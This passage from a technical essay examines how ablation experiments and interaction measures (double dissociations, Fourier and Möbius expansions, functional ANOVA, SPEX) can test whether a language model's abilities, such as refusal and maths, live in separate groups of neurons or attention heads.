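| 5% | 14.1 / 10.2 | 2.6 | 43.0 / 16.6 |

The contrast between domains is significant at every threshold, but the cross-effects grow quickly as more neurons are disabled. This model's average cross-effect is within a 3-point limit at 0.1% but exceeds it at 1%. The within-domain drop more than doubles between 0.1% and 5%, so neurons outside the top 0.1% also contribute a lot, though they are less specialised. Some of the extra cross-effect may be general damage, since 5% of this model's MLP neurons is about 88,000. Disabling random groups of the same size would show how much, but Han and colleagues report no such test. Their null model shuffles the domain labels of the tasks, which tests whether the grouping into domains matters, not whether a cross-effect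 exceeds what disabling any 88,000 neurons would cause.

The replacement value also affects how much the top 0.1% of neurons seems to matter. Replacing the activations of physical reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B with those from the altered problem lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by 14.9 points. Replacing them with average activations lowered it by only 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 on tasks in other domains. Activations from the altered problem add evidence for the wrong answer, while average activations only remove evidence for the right one. So these neurons can steer the model to a wrong answer, but the model loses little accuracy without them. The 1.8-point drop is the more relevant result for a developer who wants to delete an ability by removing its top neurons.

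The method could miss some shared components at any threshold. A neuron that does the same thing on both versions of a problem, such as tracking the answer format, scores zero however much the answer depends on it. Han and colleagues also computed scores only for MLP neurons, and only at the last token before the answer. The results therefore omit attention heads, and neurons that matter only at earlier tokens, even if all four domains share them.

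Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* that a network can combine specialised parts with a vital shared core. They looked for weights important to one language and for weights important to all the languages they studied. Zeroing the top 1% of the language-specific weights caused selective damage. Zeroing the top 1% of the shared weights in a model with 7 billion parameters raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Testing only the language-specific weights would have shown a clear separation between languages but missed the weights they all depend on.

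### From a double dissociation to modules

Psychologists inferred separate modules from selective damage long before anyone tried it on language models. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, recounts a classic case involving two patients with brain damage. HM could repeat a short list of digits but could not form new long-term memories. KF could barely hold two digits in mind but learned new material normally. Psychologists at the time thought that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, and KF's case counted heavily against that model. Spelled out for networks, the argument from such a pattern runs:

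1. Ablating group A lowers behaviour 1 and spares behaviour 2.
2. Ablating group B lowers behaviour 2 and spares behaviour 1.
3. Ablation only removes something, and the rest of the network works as before.
4. The pattern does not come from one shared resource that the two behaviours need to different degrees.
5. No other arrangement explains the pattern as well as separate modules do.

The conclusion is that A and B contain separate modules for the two behaviours.

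Ablating a network avoids a problem with comparing patients, whose brains may have been organised differently before their injuries. A researcher can ablate each group of components in a separate copy of the same network. The weights also stay fixed during the test, so the network cannot relearn. The rest of the network may still work differently after ablation, because other components can compensate within a single run and unnatural activations can disturb later layers.

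#### Tasks that differ in difficulty

A single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task but not another, is weak evidence for separate modules because the impaired task may be harder. For example, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones need not have a separate module for rare words. Teuber, the psychologist who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, wanted to rule out this explanation by finding a second patient with the reverse pattern. The second patient rules it out only if the researcher makes the right comparison.

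Suppose refusal and maths use the same neurons. As more of these neurons are disabled, maths performance falls steadily, while refusal is unaffected at first and then drops sharply. A mild ablation lowers maths by 20 points and refusal by 0, and a severe one lowers maths by 60 points and refusal by 85. The mild ablation mainly harms maths and the severe one mainly harms refusal, even though both abilities use the same neurons.

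The columns of the matrix show this, because the severe ablation harms *both* behaviours more than the other does. Davies describes the stricter condition that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice proposed. Ablating A must harm behaviour 1 more than ablating B does, and ablating B must harm behaviour 2 more than ablating A does. A single pool cannot meet this condition if losing more of it never improves either behaviour. The refusal and maths example meets it, since the drops are 85 against 1 for refusal and 50 against 1 for maths.

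A researcher can also ablate each group gradually, say a tenth at a time, and plot refusal against maths. If both abilities depend on a single pool, the points from both ablations lie on one rising curve. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, turned this idea into a general test. They argue that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation, and recommend looking for a "reversed association", in which two scores rise together between some conditions but move in opposite directions between others. The refusal and maths example contains one. Between both groups off and the intact network, refusal rises from 9% to 95% and maths from 29% to 80%. Between A off and B off, refusal rises from 10% to 94% while maths falls from 79% to 30%.

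This result rules out a single process if each score only rises or only falls as that process works better. The assumption sometimes fails in networks. In the pruning experiment on OPT and Galactica, performance occasionally rose after further deletions. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij add that a reversed association does not prove that two processes are independent. For example, if process 1 has strength p and process 2 has strength −p², a score that adds the two is p − p², which rises until p = 0.5 and then falls. This score can form a reversed association with another score even though the first process completely determines the second.

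#### Shared modules with unequal demands

Suppose refusal and maths both use the same two modules, but refusal depends more on the first and maths more on the second. Davies points out that partial damage to each module can then produce a double dissociation, even though neither module serves only one behaviour.

Complete ablation can expose this arrangement, because disabling all of the first module should harm both behaviours if both need it. Neuropsychologists can study only the injuries their patients have, but a researcher with a network can remove 10%, 50% and 100% of a group and measure the cross-effects each time. Han and colleagues' thresholds are a partial version of this test. Unequal demands on shared modules would produce the growing cross-effects they found, but so would general damage, which is another reason to compare the results with those from removing random groups of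 equal size.

#### Dissociations in networks without modules

The best-known counterexample is a network in Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. Plaut describes it as having no separable components, yet some damage mainly impaired its reading of abstract words and other damage mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains how this happened. The network represented concrete words with more features of meaning than abstract words. One set of connections led from spelling towards meaning, and a second set cleaned up the resulting pattern of features. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up connections, so damage there hurt them more, while damage to the connections from spelling hurt abstract words more. Bullinaria replies that the two sets of connections did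 contribute differently, and that the dispute is mainly over whether to call them modules. By the definition used here they need not be modules, because damage that mostly impairs one kind of word can still have a large effect on the other.

Plaut's network was also small, with only 10 units in each hidden or clean-up layer. Bullinaria shows that in small networks a single unit can contribute so much that it acts as a module by itself, and that many apparent double dissociations disappear as the number of hidden units grows. Increasing the size does not remove every problem. He also reports that global damage to a network without modules produced a strong double dissociation between common exceptions to a rule and rare regular cases. How fast performance on each kind declined depended on whether he removed units or connections. Matching the damage therefore means using the same type and a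 similar amount of ablation for both groups.

Chance can also produce dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism whose apparent dissociations are the tails of a bell curve. Suppose disabling a random group of units lowers refusal and maths scores by 5 points each on average, and the two effects vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. Among 1,000 such groups, the most lopsided group in each direction will harm one behaviour about 14 points more than the other. A researcher who published only those two groups would appear to have found two modules. Researchers can prevent this error by choosing groups on separate data and reporting the whole distribution for random groups.

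#### Modules or a gradual change

Davies concludes that a double dissociation never proves modularity, but can make it the best available explanation. How strongly it supports modularity depends on which other explanations remain. One is that function changes gradually across the system, with no boundaries. For example, two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, yet nobody would say each part of the visual field has its own module.

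For a language model, the equivalent would be neurons that specialise by topic, so that tasks with more similar prompts share more neurons. In Han and colleagues' data, grouping tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains much better than grouping them by prompt similarity, with agreement of 0.78 against at most 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their prompt similarity predicted. But this effect was much smaller when the researchers measured similarity with a model that compares the meanings of whole sentences (a coefficient of 0.14) than when they used measures based on individual words (0.38 to 0.47). Some of the apparent division between domains may therefore be a gradual difference in what the prompts are about.

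## Testing by disabling parts together

Suppose a model has two groups of attention heads, and either group can make it refuse a harmful request. Ablating one group alone changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who ablates only one group at a time would conclude that neither matters for refusal. To find the dependence, the researcher has to ablate both together.

In the first section's notation, where s(a, b) is the score with each group on (1) or off (0), the interaction between the groups is

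I = s(1, 1) − s(0, 1) − s(1, 0) + s(0, 0)

The interaction I is the score with A and B both on, minus the score with only A off, minus the score with only B off, plus the score with both off. It equals the drop in score from ablating A while B is on, minus the drop from ablating A while B is off. If I is zero, ablating A changes the score by the same amount whether B is on or off.

| | Both on | A off | B off | Both off | Interaction |
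|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both groups are needed (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Contributions add up | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The loss from ablating both groups equals the sum of the separate losses minus I. In the OR case, the separate losses are zero but the joint loss is 1, so single ablations understate the groups' contributions. In the AND case, single ablations overstate them, because each group seems to account for the whole behaviour.

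### More than two components

With n components there are 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. Let xᵢ be 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off. Any score can then be written as a sum with one term for each set T of components, called the Möbius expansion:

s(x) = Σ m(T) × (product of xᵢ for i in T), summed over all sets T

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |U|) s(U), summed over all subsets U of T

Here s(U) is the score when only the components in U are on, and |T| is the number of components in T. For two components, m({1, 2}) is the interaction I. The OR case is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and the AND case is x₁x₂.

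The Möbius terms describe what happens as components are switched on one by one, starting with all of them off, so the term for a pair can differ from the pair's interaction in the intact network. If a behaviour needs three components, so that s = x₁x₂x₃, the term for components 1 and 2 is zero, because nothing works while component 3 is off. In the intact network, where component 3 is on, their interaction is +1. A report of an interaction between two components should therefore include the state of the others.

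The Fourier expansion averages over the states of the others instead. It replaces xᵢ with zᵢ, which is +1 when component i is on and −1 when it is off:

s = Σ c(T) × (product of zᵢ for i in T)

c(T) = the average, over all 2ⁿ patterns, of s × (product of zᵢ for i in T)

With two components, c({1, 2}) = I/4. The OR case becomes ¾ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ − ¼z₁z₂.

### Why the crossing terms decide the matter

We can divide the components into two groups, A and B, and call a term *crossing* if its set contains members of both. A score is additively separable across A and B exactly when every crossing term is zero.

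If all crossing terms are zero, each remaining term involves only members of A, only members of B, or no components. The A terms and the constant sum to a function f of group A, and the B terms sum to a function g of group B, so s = f + g.

For the other direction, suppose that s = f + g, and take any set T that contains a member i of A and a member j of B. The formula for m(T) adds and subtracts scores over all subsets of T. We can pair each subset that lacks j with the same subset plus j. Since f depends only on group A, it has the same value for both subsets, and these values cancel because they have opposite signs in the formula. The values of g cancel in the same way when we pair subsets with and without i, so m(T) = 0.

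The Fourier terms vanish for a similar reason. Neither f nor the other z's in the product depend on zⱼ, which is +1 in half of the patterns and −1 in the other half, so the average of f times the product is zero. The same argument with zᵢ shows that the average of g times the product is also zero. A crossing term can differ in size between the two expansions, but if all crossing terms are zero in one expansion, they are all zero in the other.

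Testing whole groups is much less demanding than testing every crossing term. The interaction from switching A and B on and off as wholes equals the sum of all the crossing Möbius terms, and these can cancel. Suppose component a₁ of group A makes group B raise the refusal rate by 30 points and component a₂ makes B lower it by 30:

s = 50 + 30a₁b − 30a₂b

The score is 50 whether both groups are on, either one is off, or both are off, so I = 0. But once a₂ is off, a₁ and B have an interaction of 30 points. A zero interaction between whole groups therefore supports removing or replacing a whole group, but not editing part of one. With ten components in each group, there are 1,046,529 crossing terms, and the next section covers how to estimate that many with little compute.

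### How much of the variation crosses

In a real network few crossing terms will be exactly zero, so it helps to measure how large they are together. The squared Fourier coefficients, leaving out the constant, add up to the variance of the score across all patterns. The share of this variance in crossing terms is

C = Σ c(T)² over crossing sets ÷ Σ c(T)² over all non-empty sets

C is 0 when the score is additively separable. It is 1/3 in both the OR case and the AND case, where the three non-constant coefficients are equal in size. It reaches 1 when a behaviour appears only if exactly one of two groups is on, because then neither group has any effect on average.

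This measure weights every pattern equally. With 100 components, a typical pattern has about 50 of them off, and the network may barely work in that state. To test a claim about small edits, a researcher could instead switch each component off 5% of the time and compute the corresponding terms with the averaging method described below.

Statisticians developed a similar measure for prediction models with many inputs. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from the partial dependence of a model on input j, written Fⱼ. This is the average prediction when input j is held at a chosen value and the other inputs take the values they have in the data. Fⱼₖ is the same average with two inputs held fixed. After shifting every function to have a mean of zero, they define

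H² = Σ (Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² ÷ Σ Fⱼₖ², summed over the data

For two groups that are on and off equally often, with nothing else varying, H² equals C. With more inputs, the two can differ greatly, because the denominator of H² includes only the variation that comes from inputs j and k. If two components change refusal by a tenth of a point, and only in combination, H² is 1. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole prediction when looking for influential interactions.

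The choice of denominator may explain a failure described in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018). On a standard artificial dataset, H missed the true interaction between two inputs and gave its highest scores to two pairs of inputs absent from the true formula. An irrelevant pair has almost no variation in its denominator, so a little noise in the fitted model can produce a high ratio.

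H is also rarely zero in a finite sample, even without a true interaction. To estimate the values expected by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions to create artificial datasets, and repeat the whole analysis on each one.

### Continuous inputs and correlated inputs

A group need not be fully on or fully off. A researcher can multiply its activity by any number between 0 and 1, or vary the prompt instead. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) extends the expansion to these cases by replacing sums over patterns with averages. For two independent inputs:

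f₀ = the overall average of s

f_A(a) = the average of s over b − f₀

f_B(b) = the average of s over a − f₀

f_AB(a, b) = s(a, b) − f_A(a) − f_B(b) − f₀

With more inputs, each term is an average over the inputs outside its set, minus the terms for all smaller sets contained in it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *ORACLE* that when inputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability, this decomposition reduces to the classical analysis of two-level experiments, which is the Fourier expansion above.

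The averaging rule is essential because a function can otherwise be split into terms in many ways. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* describes how networks trained to learn the terms without such a rule give unstable answers. In *Neural-ANOVA*, Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024) give the example of the function 2x₁, which can also be written as x₁ − x₂ + (x₁ + x₂). The averaging rule excludes this second version, which contains a term in both inputs although x₂ has no effect.

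For smooth scores, another test uses the mixed derivative ∂²s/∂a∂b, which measures how quickly the effect of a small change in a varies with b. If it is zero everywhere, the score is additive. Integrating it over the strengths of both groups from 0 to 1 gives exactly the interaction I.

*KAN 2.0* (2024) tests for modular structure by computing the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs and checking whether every entry linking input group A to input group B is zero. To test for a product of two functions, it applies the same check to the logarithm of the output. The paper concerns Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection, but its tests also work on ordinary networks.

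In two small examples, both kinds of network had the correct structure by the end of training. One example was sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), in which x₁ is separate from x₂ and x₃, which are not separate from each other. Early in training, the test found all three inputs to be separate, so its result may reflect incomplete training.

The paper also warns that results can depend on the random seed and the threshold for calling a derivative zero. A network can match a function closely and still have very different second derivatives. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100(a + b)) to an additive score changes it by at most 0.01 but can raise the size of the mixed derivative from zero to as much as 100. The opposite error occurs in networks of rectified linear units. Their output consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so the mixed derivative is zero almost everywhere, however strongly the inputs interact.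 Researchers should instead compare these networks' scores at well-separated settings.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If x₁ and x₂ are almost always equal, so are x₁² and x₁x₂. Friedman and Popescu point out that a model trained on such data may therefore contain an interaction even if the process that produced the data has none. Ablation avoids this problem because the researcher sets the switches independently. The problem still occurs if the inputs are the natural activities of two groups. For example, a group that detects harmful intent and one that detects violent words would be active on many of the same prompts.

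The result also depends on the type of average. Partial dependence combines each value of x₁ with all the usual values of x₂, including combinations that never occur. Kim and colleagues instead define the terms by conditional averages, which use only the values of x₂ that occur with a given x₁. Suppose the score is simply x₁, with a mean of zero, and x₂ always equals x₁. The conditional averages given x₁ and given x₂ are x₁ and x₂, so the interaction term is x₁ − x₁ − x₂ = −x₂, even though x₂ has no effect on the score. Partial dependence correctly gives zero, but it requires running the network in states that may never occur naturally.

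### The verdict depends on the scale

Consider a model in which groups A and B each add 2 to the log-odds of refusing:

| Measure | Both on | A off | B off | Both off | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of refusing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of refusing | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.5 | −0.28 |

The groups' effects are perfectly additive on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, however, ablating one group lowers the probability by 10 points and ablating the other as well lowers it by another 38, so the groups look like partial backups for each other. The Fourier coefficients are about 0.12 for each group and −0.07 for the crossing term, so C = 0.07² ÷ (2 × 0.12² + 0.07²), or about 14% when calculated from the unrounded coefficients. This apparent interaction arises only because the probability has little room to rise above 0.98.

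Choosing the scale after seeing the scores can often remove an interaction. Whenever each ablation lowers the score and ablating both lowers it further, some increasing transformation makes I zero. Such a transformation can give the two middle scores any values that keep their order, as long as it puts the highest score as far above the upper one as the lowest score is below the lower one. This doesn't work in the OR and AND cases, because three of their four scores are equal and stay equal on every scale.

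A harder test is whether a single transformation works for many strengths of ablation at once. *KAN 2.0* includes such a test for scores of the form s = F(f(a) + g(b)), where F is an unknown scale. The ratio of the two slopes is

(∂s/∂a) ÷ (∂s/∂b) = f′(a) ÷ g′(b)

because the slope of F cancels. The ratio must therefore be a function of a times a function of b. The probabilities in the table pass if the log-odds are 2a + 2b at every strength in between, since the ratio is then always 1.

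The claim that a behaviour depends only on its own group avoids this difficulty. If ablating B leaves a score unchanged, it also leaves every transformation of that score unchanged. The choice of scale still affects how large a cross-effect looks, but it can't produce one where there is none.

### Modules in a chain

In the first section's example, a harm detector (group A) feeds a refuser (group B). Their interaction is 95 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 85 points, and C is 1/3, as in any AND case. But an engineer could replace the detector without touching the refuser if the new detector sent the same kind of signal. So an interaction rules out additive separability, but the parts can still be modular in the sense that each can be changed separately.

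*KAN 2.0* describes a test that suits this arrangement better. It checks whether a score has the form

s = g(h(x₁, …, xₖ), the other inputs)

so that the first k inputs affect the result only through one number, h. If this is so, changing the other inputs can make the first k matter more or less, but cannot change their importance relative to one another. For (x₁ + 2x₂)x₃, with x₃ positive, the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are x₃ and 2x₃, always in the ratio 1 to 2. For x₁x₃ + x₂ the slopes are x₃ and 1, so the ratio changes with x₃ and no single number can summarise x₁ and x₂. A detector that sends several signals, such as the type of harm and its severity, would fail the test even if the chain were perfectly clean.

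Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, addresses the same difficulty in mental processes. In his account, two processes can be modules even when one uses information from the other. The researcher then needs to measure how well the later process works, not the information it receives.

For the detector, such a measure could be how well a probe placed after group A distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. For the refuser, it could be how often the model refuses when the researcher writes a fixed harm signal into the activations. Sternberg calls a measure "pure" if it reflects only one process. With pure measures, separate modules should produce a double dissociation, in which damage to A lowers only the detector's score and damage to B lowers only the refuser's.

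Both halves are needed. If no damage changed the refuser's score, an unchanged score after damage to A would mean little, because the measure might be insensitive. For a chain, an unchanged refuser score after damage to A is the most informative result, since the score would fall if A also influenced B by a route other than the harm signal. Damage to B cannot change the detector's score if every part of B lies in a later layer than the probe, because information in a transformer moves only forward through the layers when it processes a given token.

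### Which scale a claim implies

Researchers often have only a composite measure, such as the refusal rate, to which both modules contribute. Testing for separate modules then requires knowing or assuming how the contributions combine. Sternberg mainly considers addition and multiplication. Whatever the state of B, damage to A should lower the score by the same amount if the contributions add, and by the same proportion if they multiply.

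Suppose the intact detector recognises 90% of harmful requests and the intact refuser acts on 80% of the signals it receives. Damage lowers these rates to 60% and 40%. Assuming that the model never refuses without a signal and that the two rates are independent, the refusal rates are:

| | Refuser intact | Refuser damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector intact | 72% | 36% |
| Detector damaged | 48% | 24% |

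The ordinary interaction is 72 − 48 − 36 + 24 = 12 points. But damaging the detector removes a third of refusals in both columns (72 to 48 and 36 to 24), so the interaction of the logarithms is zero. The logarithmic test requires partial damage because complete ablation would reduce some refusal rates to zero, which has no logarithm.

Multiplication also needs an assumption that addition doesn't, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. Suppose half of the harmful prompts are easy, so that the detector and refuser both succeed every time, and the other half are hard, so that each succeeds half the time. The intact model refuses 62.5% of all prompts. If damage to either module makes that module fail on every hard prompt, the rate is 50% whether the detector, the refuser or both are damaged. The logarithms of these rates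 have an interaction of 0.22, although each kind of damage affects only one module. Analysing easy and hard prompts separately would show the reason.

The right scale therefore follows from the arrangement that someone claims to have found:

| Claimed arrangement | Scale on which separate modules have no interaction |
|---|---|
| Each behaviour uses only its own group | Any scale |
| Both groups add evidence directly to the final choice | Log-odds |
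| Both steps must succeed, with independent failures | Logarithm of the success rate |
| Either group is enough, with independent failures | Logarithm of the failure rate |

The argument for using log-odds is that the direct contributions of a transformer's parts to its output add on this scale, apart from the effect of the final rescaling step. Before that step, the last residual stream is a sum of the parts' outputs, and the log-odds between two possible next tokens is a weighted sum of the numbers in the rescaled stream.

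The best evidence comes from cases where the combination rule is known independently of the modules. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, describes an experiment in which John Kounios recorded electrical potentials on the scalp while people classified spoken words. The rule is known in this case because potentials from different sources in the brain add physically. The experiment varied whether a word was related in meaning to the word before it and how often that earlier word had been repeated. Between 600 and 800 milliseconds after the word, the two factors changed the potential by 1.3 and 2.1 microvolts, and their interaction was 0.01 microvolts, with a standard error of 0.3. Between 400 and 600 milliseconds the factors interacted substantially, so the evidence for separate processes applied only to the later period.

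Without such knowledge, every test examines the combination rule and the modules together. If the predicted pattern does not appear, the modules may not exist, the damage may have affected both, or the rule may be wrong. Sternberg accepts that researchers can learn less from a failed test than from a successful one.

Finding no interaction can also mislead. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, points out that one module can produce additive effects if it responds to a weighted sum of two factors. In a network, this could be 100 interchangeable neurons that each add one point to a score. However a researcher divides them into two groups, the interaction is zero, even though the groups have the same function. Henson also shows that one module can produce every kind of interaction if its response is non-linear enough. He recommends measuring at least two outcomes and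 looking for the reversed association described in the previous section.

Sternberg has replied to a related argument, based on a computer simulation of the Stroop task with only one process. Its proponents had described the simulation's effects as additive, which would mean that a conflicting word caused the same delay at every level of colour saturation. However, the delays at the five levels tested were 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 units. Comparing only the second and fourth levels would have shown an interaction of just 0.02, which is a reason to ablate each group in a network by several amounts. Sternberg's reply does not apply to Henson's weighted-sum example, which is exactly additive.

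### Removing single interaction terms from a language model

So far the interactions have been between components. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used functional ANOVA to study interactions between words in a prompt, and then tested which of those interactions the model uses. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. In a typical prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the model must complete a second date range of the same length that starts on May 13. The correct month is July. If A, B and C are the numbers of the three given months, the answer is D = C + (B − A), wrapping around after December.

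They ran all 1,728 combinations of three months, so the inputs were uncorrelated by design, and repeated this with ten sets of names, nouns and dates. The correct month was among the model's three most likely next tokens for 85.4% of prompts with three different months, where guessing would give 25%. At each layer, they split the activation at the last token into eight parts:

activation = mean + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

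For example, h_AB is the average activation for a given A and B over all values of C, minus h_A, h_B and the overall mean. The parts add up exactly to the activation and are uncorrelated across the full set of prompts, so each accounts for a definite share of the variance.

The AB term's share peaked at layer 15, where the term depended largely on the difference B − A. Around layers 17 and 18, its share fell while the ABC term's rose sharply and that term began to depend on the answer D. This suggests that the model first computes the interval and then adds it to the third month.

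To test whether the model uses these terms, the researchers subtracted one of them from the activation at a single layer and ran the remaining layers. Removing the AB term lowered accuracy most between layers 15 and 17, while removing the ABC term lowered it sharply after layer 17. Removing the BC or CA term had little effect at any layer, although these terms also varied systematically with the differences between their months. A clear pattern in an interaction term is therefore not evidence that the model uses it. In control prompts that only listed months, the pair terms showed similar patterns but accounted for little of the variance, and the ABC term almost vanished.

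They also did the reverse, keeping only the mean and one interaction term. Keeping the AB term preserved accuracy up to about layer 17. Keeping the ABC term in later layers raised accuracy above that of the unmodified model, perhaps because the other terms interfere with the answer. The model can recover some information from earlier tokens after this intervention, so the researchers compared these results with those from keeping the mean alone. The order of events was the same in all seven models they studied (3 to 24 billion parameters), though the change was more gradual in the Gemma models.

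Two further experiments support the idea of a chain. When the researchers removed the AB term at layer 15, the ABC term no longer grew at layer 18. When they replaced the AB term with one from prompts about hours on a clock, the model recovered much of the lost accuracy in naming months, so the later step can apparently use an interval that the model worked out from a different kind of prompt. In the Llama models, terms from the hours prompts improved the answers about months, but terms from the months prompts made the answers about hours worse.

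These results concern pieces of information, not parts of the network that a developer could protect or delete. The researchers subtract a different vector for each pair of months, and they don't assign the interval or the answer to particular neurons or heads. The task also requires interactions whatever the network's structure, because months wrap around at the end of the year and the right answer therefore can't be a sum of separate contributions from the three months. Refusal requires interactions too. "Kill" is harmless before "the process" and harmful before "my neighbour", so a model that refuses correctly must combine the words. An interaction between words is therefore not evidence against a separate refusal module. To test for such a module, a researcher still has to switch components on and off.

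## Finding interactions among hundreds of components

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, which makes 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs of heads. Measuring every pair's interaction takes one run with all heads on, one with each head off and one with each pair off. The table shows how the number of runs grows. The times assume 1.7 seconds per run, which is how long Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) took in *ProxySPEX* to measure this model's accuracy on 120 questions with one H100 graphics processor.

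| Interactions measured | Runs for 96 heads | Runs for 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4,657 (2 hours) | 524,801 (10 days) |
| Pairs and triples | 147,537 (3 days) | 178,957,825 (10 years) |
| All subsets | 8 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Testing every pair looks feasible, but these runs measure each pair only while every other head is active. They miss interactions among three heads that can each substitute for the others, because the output doesn't change until all three are off. The Fourier terms in the previous section average over the states of all the other heads, and calculating even one of them exactly requires running the network on every subset of heads. Every practical method therefore has to assume something about which interactions exist.

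### Weights, averages and grids

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, avoided ablation altogether. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, uses the fact that two inputs to a simple feedforward network can interact only if their paths meet at some hidden unit. For each unit in the first hidden layer, it calculates

strength = (unit's influence on the output) × (average weight from the inputs in question)

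The influence is the product of the absolute weights of all later layers. The "average" must be zero if any input has a zero weight, which allows the smallest weight but rules out the ordinary mean.

This method needs no extra runs, but it misses interactions that first arise in later layers, and because it uses absolute values, it can't detect when effects cancel. If two units both compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero, yet both units count as evidence of an interaction. The method also doesn't work for transformers, because attention heads recompute the strength of the links between tokens for each input.

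Shapley interaction indices, which come from game theory, do use ablation. For a pair of components, the index is a weighted average of the interaction I over the states of the others:

index = Σ w(T) × I(T), summed over all sets T of other components that are on

The related Banzhaf index weights every on/off state of the other components equally, which makes it four times the pair's Fourier term. The Shapley version gives equal total weight to each number of other components that are on. With 96 heads, the state in which all 94 others are on has a weight of 1/95, compared with 1/2⁹⁴ for Banzhaf. The Shapley index is therefore more informative about small edits to a working network.

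Calculating the indices exactly requires a run for every subset of components, and Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, attempted this by brute force only for up to 25 components. They describe the main estimation methods as either fast or accurate. SHAP-IQ reuses each run for every interaction but gives noisy results, while KernelSHAP-IQ fits a regression that needs impractically many runs when there are many terms. Interactions can also cancel out when averaged. If two heads have an interaction of +30 when a third head is on and −30 when it is off, the pair's index is zero, and the dependence appears only in the index for all three.

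ORACLE, the functional ANOVA method of Kim and colleagues, divides each input into a few levels and fits a table of effects for each input and each pair. It then recentres the tables so that their rows and columns average zero. Interactions among three or more inputs stay in the residual. For components that are either on or off, the number of coefficients equals the number of runs given for pairs in the table above, and least squares needs at least that many runs to determine them. Kim and colleagues recommend the method for tabular data with a small or moderate number of meaningful inputs.

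For very small sets of components, a researcher can test every combination without relying on assumptions. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) studied groups of five attention heads, ablating each group's 31 non-empty subsets and measuring how far the effects were from additive. But the study chose those heads by their individual effects, so it likely left out heads that back each other up.

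### SPEX: telling interactions apart by flipping switches

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed *SPEX* for up to about 1,000 words or sentences in a prompt, but it applies to any components that can be turned on or off. It assumes that only a few interactions are large (sparsity) and that most of these involve few components (low order).

1. **Tie the components together.** Connect each component at random to some of eight master switches, so that its state depends on whether an odd number of them are on. Eight switches have 256 settings. Run the model with all of them.
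2. **Transform the scores.** A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 numbers. Each is the sum of many original coefficients that the master switches cannot tell apart. If large coefficients are rare, most of these sums contain at most one.
3. **Identify the interaction in each sum.** Flip a chosen set of components in all 256 patterns and run them again. A sum changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of the flipped components. Suppose a sum of −4 comes from heads 3 and 7. Flipping head 3 changes it to +4, while flipping head 5, or heads 3 and 7 together, leaves it at −4.
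4. **Resolve collisions.** Repeat the procedure with two other random sets of ties. Interactions that share a sum in one set will probably be apart in another. Subtract each identified interaction from the other sums that contain it, and look again.

Flipping 1,024 heads one at a time would take 1,024 rounds. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which heads to flip, so it can identify an interaction of up to t of the n components in about t × log₂(n) rounds. The paper sets t = 5, so 1,024 heads need about 50 rounds, or 3 × 256 × 50 = 38,400 runs. At 1.7 seconds per run, this takes about 18 hours.

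An earlier algorithm searched for sparse Möbius terms instead, but Kang and colleagues report that it failed because of noise. A Möbius term for five components adds and subtracts 32 scores, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier term averages over many scores.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that tests a SPEX result by replacing the words it identified. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, gave the right answer only 8% of the time to a version of the trolley problem with one clearly correct choice. A method that scores words individually attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with synonyms made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four almost eliminated the errors.

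### ProxySPEX: boosted trees instead of a code

ProxySPEX adds the assumption that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if an interaction is large, the terms for its subsets are usually large too. Butler and colleagues tested this on the largest interactions that SPEX had found in movie reviews and captioned images. They removed one member at a time and found that the smaller set was also among the largest consistently more than 80% of the time. But these were interactions among words and image patches, and attention heads may behave differently.

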